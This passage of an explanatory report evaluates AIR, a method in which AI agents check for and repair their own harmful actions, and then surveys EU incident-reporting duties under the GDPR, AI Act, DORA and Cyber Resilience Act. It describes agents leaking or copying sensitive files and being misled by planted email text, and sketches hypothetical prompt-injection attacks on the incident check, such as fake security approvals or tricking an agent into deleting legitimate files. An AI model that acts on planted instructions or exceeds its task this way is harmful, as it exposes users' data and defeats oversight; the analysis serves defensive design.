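In one example, using the tool that runs Python code triggers a check for whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule that blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into user folders.

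Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on coding agents, agents that do household tasks in a simulation, and agents that operate a web browser. All of them used GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. The table combines the results for each type of agent and leaves out tasks in which the agent refused or failed to do anything harmful.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to check | Average time to repair |
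|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that allowed repair | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
| Simulated household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

AIR's detection rate was above 90% for every type of agent, and it raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. By the 3/N rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. That would matter for an assistant that handles thousands of harmless tasks a week, especially since each alarm ends the task.

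The checks also made safe household tasks take 44% longer and safe browser tasks 40% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks in parallel with a smaller model, after a short delay between steps. This would save time, but an agent making a call every two seconds could make three to six more calls during a check that took as long as those in the table.

The most important limit is in the code results, where Xiao and colleagues treated repair as inapplicable in 18 of the 25 categories, including posting sensitive files online, reading them and deleting them. Those categories accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR checks for an incident after the tool has run, so when it responds to a leak, the data has already left and it can only try to prevent another leak.

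Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of 100 code tasks three times, keeping the new rules from each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none. Household incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because each round used the same tasks, the test shows that the rules stop familiar incidents from recurring, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a new kind of attack.

### Can a misled agent judge its own conduct?

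AIR relies on the agent to decide whether an incident has happened and to carry out the repair, so it may be unreliable against prompt injection. If a stranger's email has caused the model to accept a claim that supplier 412 changed banks, the same model may classify the new account number as correct and repair nothing.

The objection is less decisive than it sounds because ordinary software selects the rule according to the tool used, so the model can't simply skip the check. The check is also narrower than the original task. A model that copied a file without considering the danger may still answer correctly when asked whether a sensitive file is now in an open folder. In the browser tests, AIR detected 12 of the 13 incidents involving phishing emails and websites.

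Those phishing attempts were meant to deceive the agent during its task, but none of the tests used planted text aimed at the incident check itself, such as a false statement that the security team had approved the copying. The check draws on the agent's recent context, which may contain such text. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and they propose sending cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence. That safeguard could fail if the deception leaves the agent highly confident.

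An attacker might also exploit the repair. If planted text led the agent to mistake a legitimate file for a leaked copy, the agent would delete it as a safety measure. The attack could also distort the rule the agent writes afterwards, which is based on the incident and applied to later tasks. Nobody has shown these attacks against AIR, but they follow from letting the model act on its own judgement.

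When the researchers removed the written repair instructions and let the agent work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for household agents and from 98% to 77% for browser agents. These rates come from a separate comparison and differ slightly from the table. GPT-5 could also write the rules itself, but it sometimes prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

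A company can keep AIR's rule format while taking the decision away from the misled agent. For the wholesaler, ordinary code could compare each new bank account with the list of accounts confirmed by phone, and a separate program could cancel the payment. Where a check needs judgement, a second model could examine the database without seeing the email. It could pause the assistant and alert someone, but would not have permission to delete or pay anything. This arrangement would catch fewer subtle incidents than a model with the full context, but planted text would be less likely to influence it.

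### Reporting to data protection authorities

Deadlines for reporting an incident externally can expire before an organisation finishes investigating. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to its supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to people is high, it generally has to tell them as well.

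Suppose the wholesaler is subject to the GDPR and learns at 3 p.m. on Thursday that its assistant has emailed out supplier records. Some of the suppliers are sole traders, so their names and bank details are personal data. The 72-hour reporting deadline is 3 p.m. on Sunday, because weekends count. If the investigation isn't finished by then, the company can still report what it knows on time and add the rest later.

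The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach covers unauthorised changes as well as leaks, so altering a sole trader's bank details could qualify even if the wholesaler cancelled the payment in time. Whether the wholesaler must report the breach depends on the risk to the sole trader, but it has to document the breach either way.

If the assistant's vendor loses the data, the vendor normally has to tell the wholesaler without undue delay, and the wholesaler reports to the authority. "Undue delay" is open to dispute, so the reporting deadline in the vendor's contract matters. An attempt that the mail service blocked may not be a breach, which is one reason to keep records that distinguish attempted actions from completed ones.

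### When Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A provider is, broadly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, while a company that only uses the system is a deployer.

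The start date is harder to state than it was when the Commission published that guidance, which gave August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment.
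- 2 August 2028 for systems covered through EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 73 is not in the postponed sections. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 and doesn't list Article 73 among the exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, likewise says the amendments change only the dates of obligations they specifically address. On this reading, Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

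But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The opposing argument is that the legislators could have postponed Article 73 and did not. Until an authority or court settles the question, a provider whose product falls under Annex III would be unwise to assume it has no duty to report.

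The wholesaler's invoice assistant probably isn't high-risk under either annex, since paying suppliers is not a listed purpose. Software that screens job applicants is much more likely to be high-risk. If a hidden sentence in a CV led such software to reject other applicants unfairly, its provider would have to consider whether this was a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance clarifies these conditions and how Article 73 interacts with other reporting duties.

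### Other reports

One incident can require several reports with different deadlines. EU financial firms must report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, incidents involving AI systems in financial services require an additional report under the AI Act only if they involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions. A bank whose agent paid the wrong supplier might therefore report only under DORA.

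Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, including software makers, to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. Prighter's *Chapter 8*, a copy of the Act's final provisions, gives 11 September 2026 as the start date for Article 14. A flaw like EchoLeak, found by researchers and fixed with no known victims, would not count as actively exploited.

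In the United States, all 50 states have their own breach notification laws, and separate federal rules cover health data, financial privacy and critical infrastructure. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to ask a lawyer which rules apply. They should do this before an incident, because finding a lawyer afterwards may take up a day of the 72 hours they have to report it.

The coalition also encourages voluntary reports to the AI provider and to other defenders, with personal data removed. The wholesaler should tell its vendor quickly, because other customers may have received the same email. It should first check that any attack text in the report is in a form that another company's assistant won't likely read and follow.
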